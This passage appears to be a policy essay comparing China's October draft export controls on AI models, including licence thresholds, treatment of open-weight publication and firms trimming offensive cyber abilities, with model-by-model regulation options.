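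On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, lists six bans and 17 licence requirements. The bans would cover tools that generate malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, while technology for finding flaws would need a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporters would also need a licence for the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as large enough to meet the parameter test, but describes that test as applying only to models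 trained on sensitive data.

GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came closest to Mythos Preview at building exploits, has well under two trillion parameters and was probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It would be covered only if it ranked in the top ten or met a separate benchmark for finding flaws. China's size tests have the same weakness as the American and European ones.

How a covered model reaches foreign users would matter as much as what it can do:

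| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| App, website or online service | Not controlled |
| Chinese provider's own servers abroad | Controlled, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Someone else's servers abroad, or a private licence to the weights | Licence required |
| Open-source publication | Exempt once public, with automatic licences planned |

The June order restricted online use of models whose weights never left Anthropic, whereas the Chinese draft would leave online use alone and control the movement of weights. China's approach makes more sense for preventing misuse, because a provider can still cut off an online customer. But the draft's exemption for published models undoes much of this advantage, because nobody can reverse publication. A company might need a licence to give its weights to one foreign hospital, but not if it had already published them.

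The exemption may not protect every release. Automatic licences would cover only technologies on the restricted list, so a developer about to publish a model with banned attack skills could still be breaking the rule. The draft was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but a duty to register exports took effect immediately. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

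Some Chinese AI companies have already restricted what they release. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The companies may have had motives besides the proposed ban. Tencent's chief AI scientist warned in November that models would soon be able to do real harm, and CrowdStrike, a security company, had found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

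The founder of Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety firm, called removing attack material from training a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. This filtering also widens the gap between a model's general and cyber capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind a leading closed model on Raschka's general measure, but a regulator who classed it by that score would overestimate its skill at attacks.

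### One rule for a class, or a decision for each model

A single rule for every model in a class lets companies plan and makes favouritism harder. The June order named only Anthropic's models, and the Business Standard column raised the possibility that officials were strong-arming a company they disliked. If a rule had required officials to treat OpenAI the same way, the order would have been easier to trust, and they might have thought harder before issuing it.

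The strongest objection is that officials have to define a class by features they can measure, and those features leave out much of the risk, including the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A rule that applies equally to every model can also have very unequal effects, since no developer can obey an order to recall published weights.

Deciding model by model avoids these problems because officials can consider safeguards, users and current alternatives, and can lift a restriction when a rival catches up. The most serious objection is that officials would have wide discretion and little time to use it well. If seven developers each released a model every 49 days, officials would face about 52 decisions a year, and a 30-day review would take up more than half the time between a developer's releases. Without published criteria, a company couldn't tell whether officials had based a decision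 on its model or on its politics.

Testing all models above a threshold the same way, but basing access on the results, would keep much of what is attractive in both approaches. Testers would evaluate each model with safeguards off and then on. Officials would use the results to decide the form of access, publish their reasons as far as security allowed, and set an expiry date. This resembles what Amodei proposed for open and closed models in July, and it would have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently without singling out Anthropic. It would work only if testers could judge safeguards in weeks and developers abroad agreed to take part before publishing their models.
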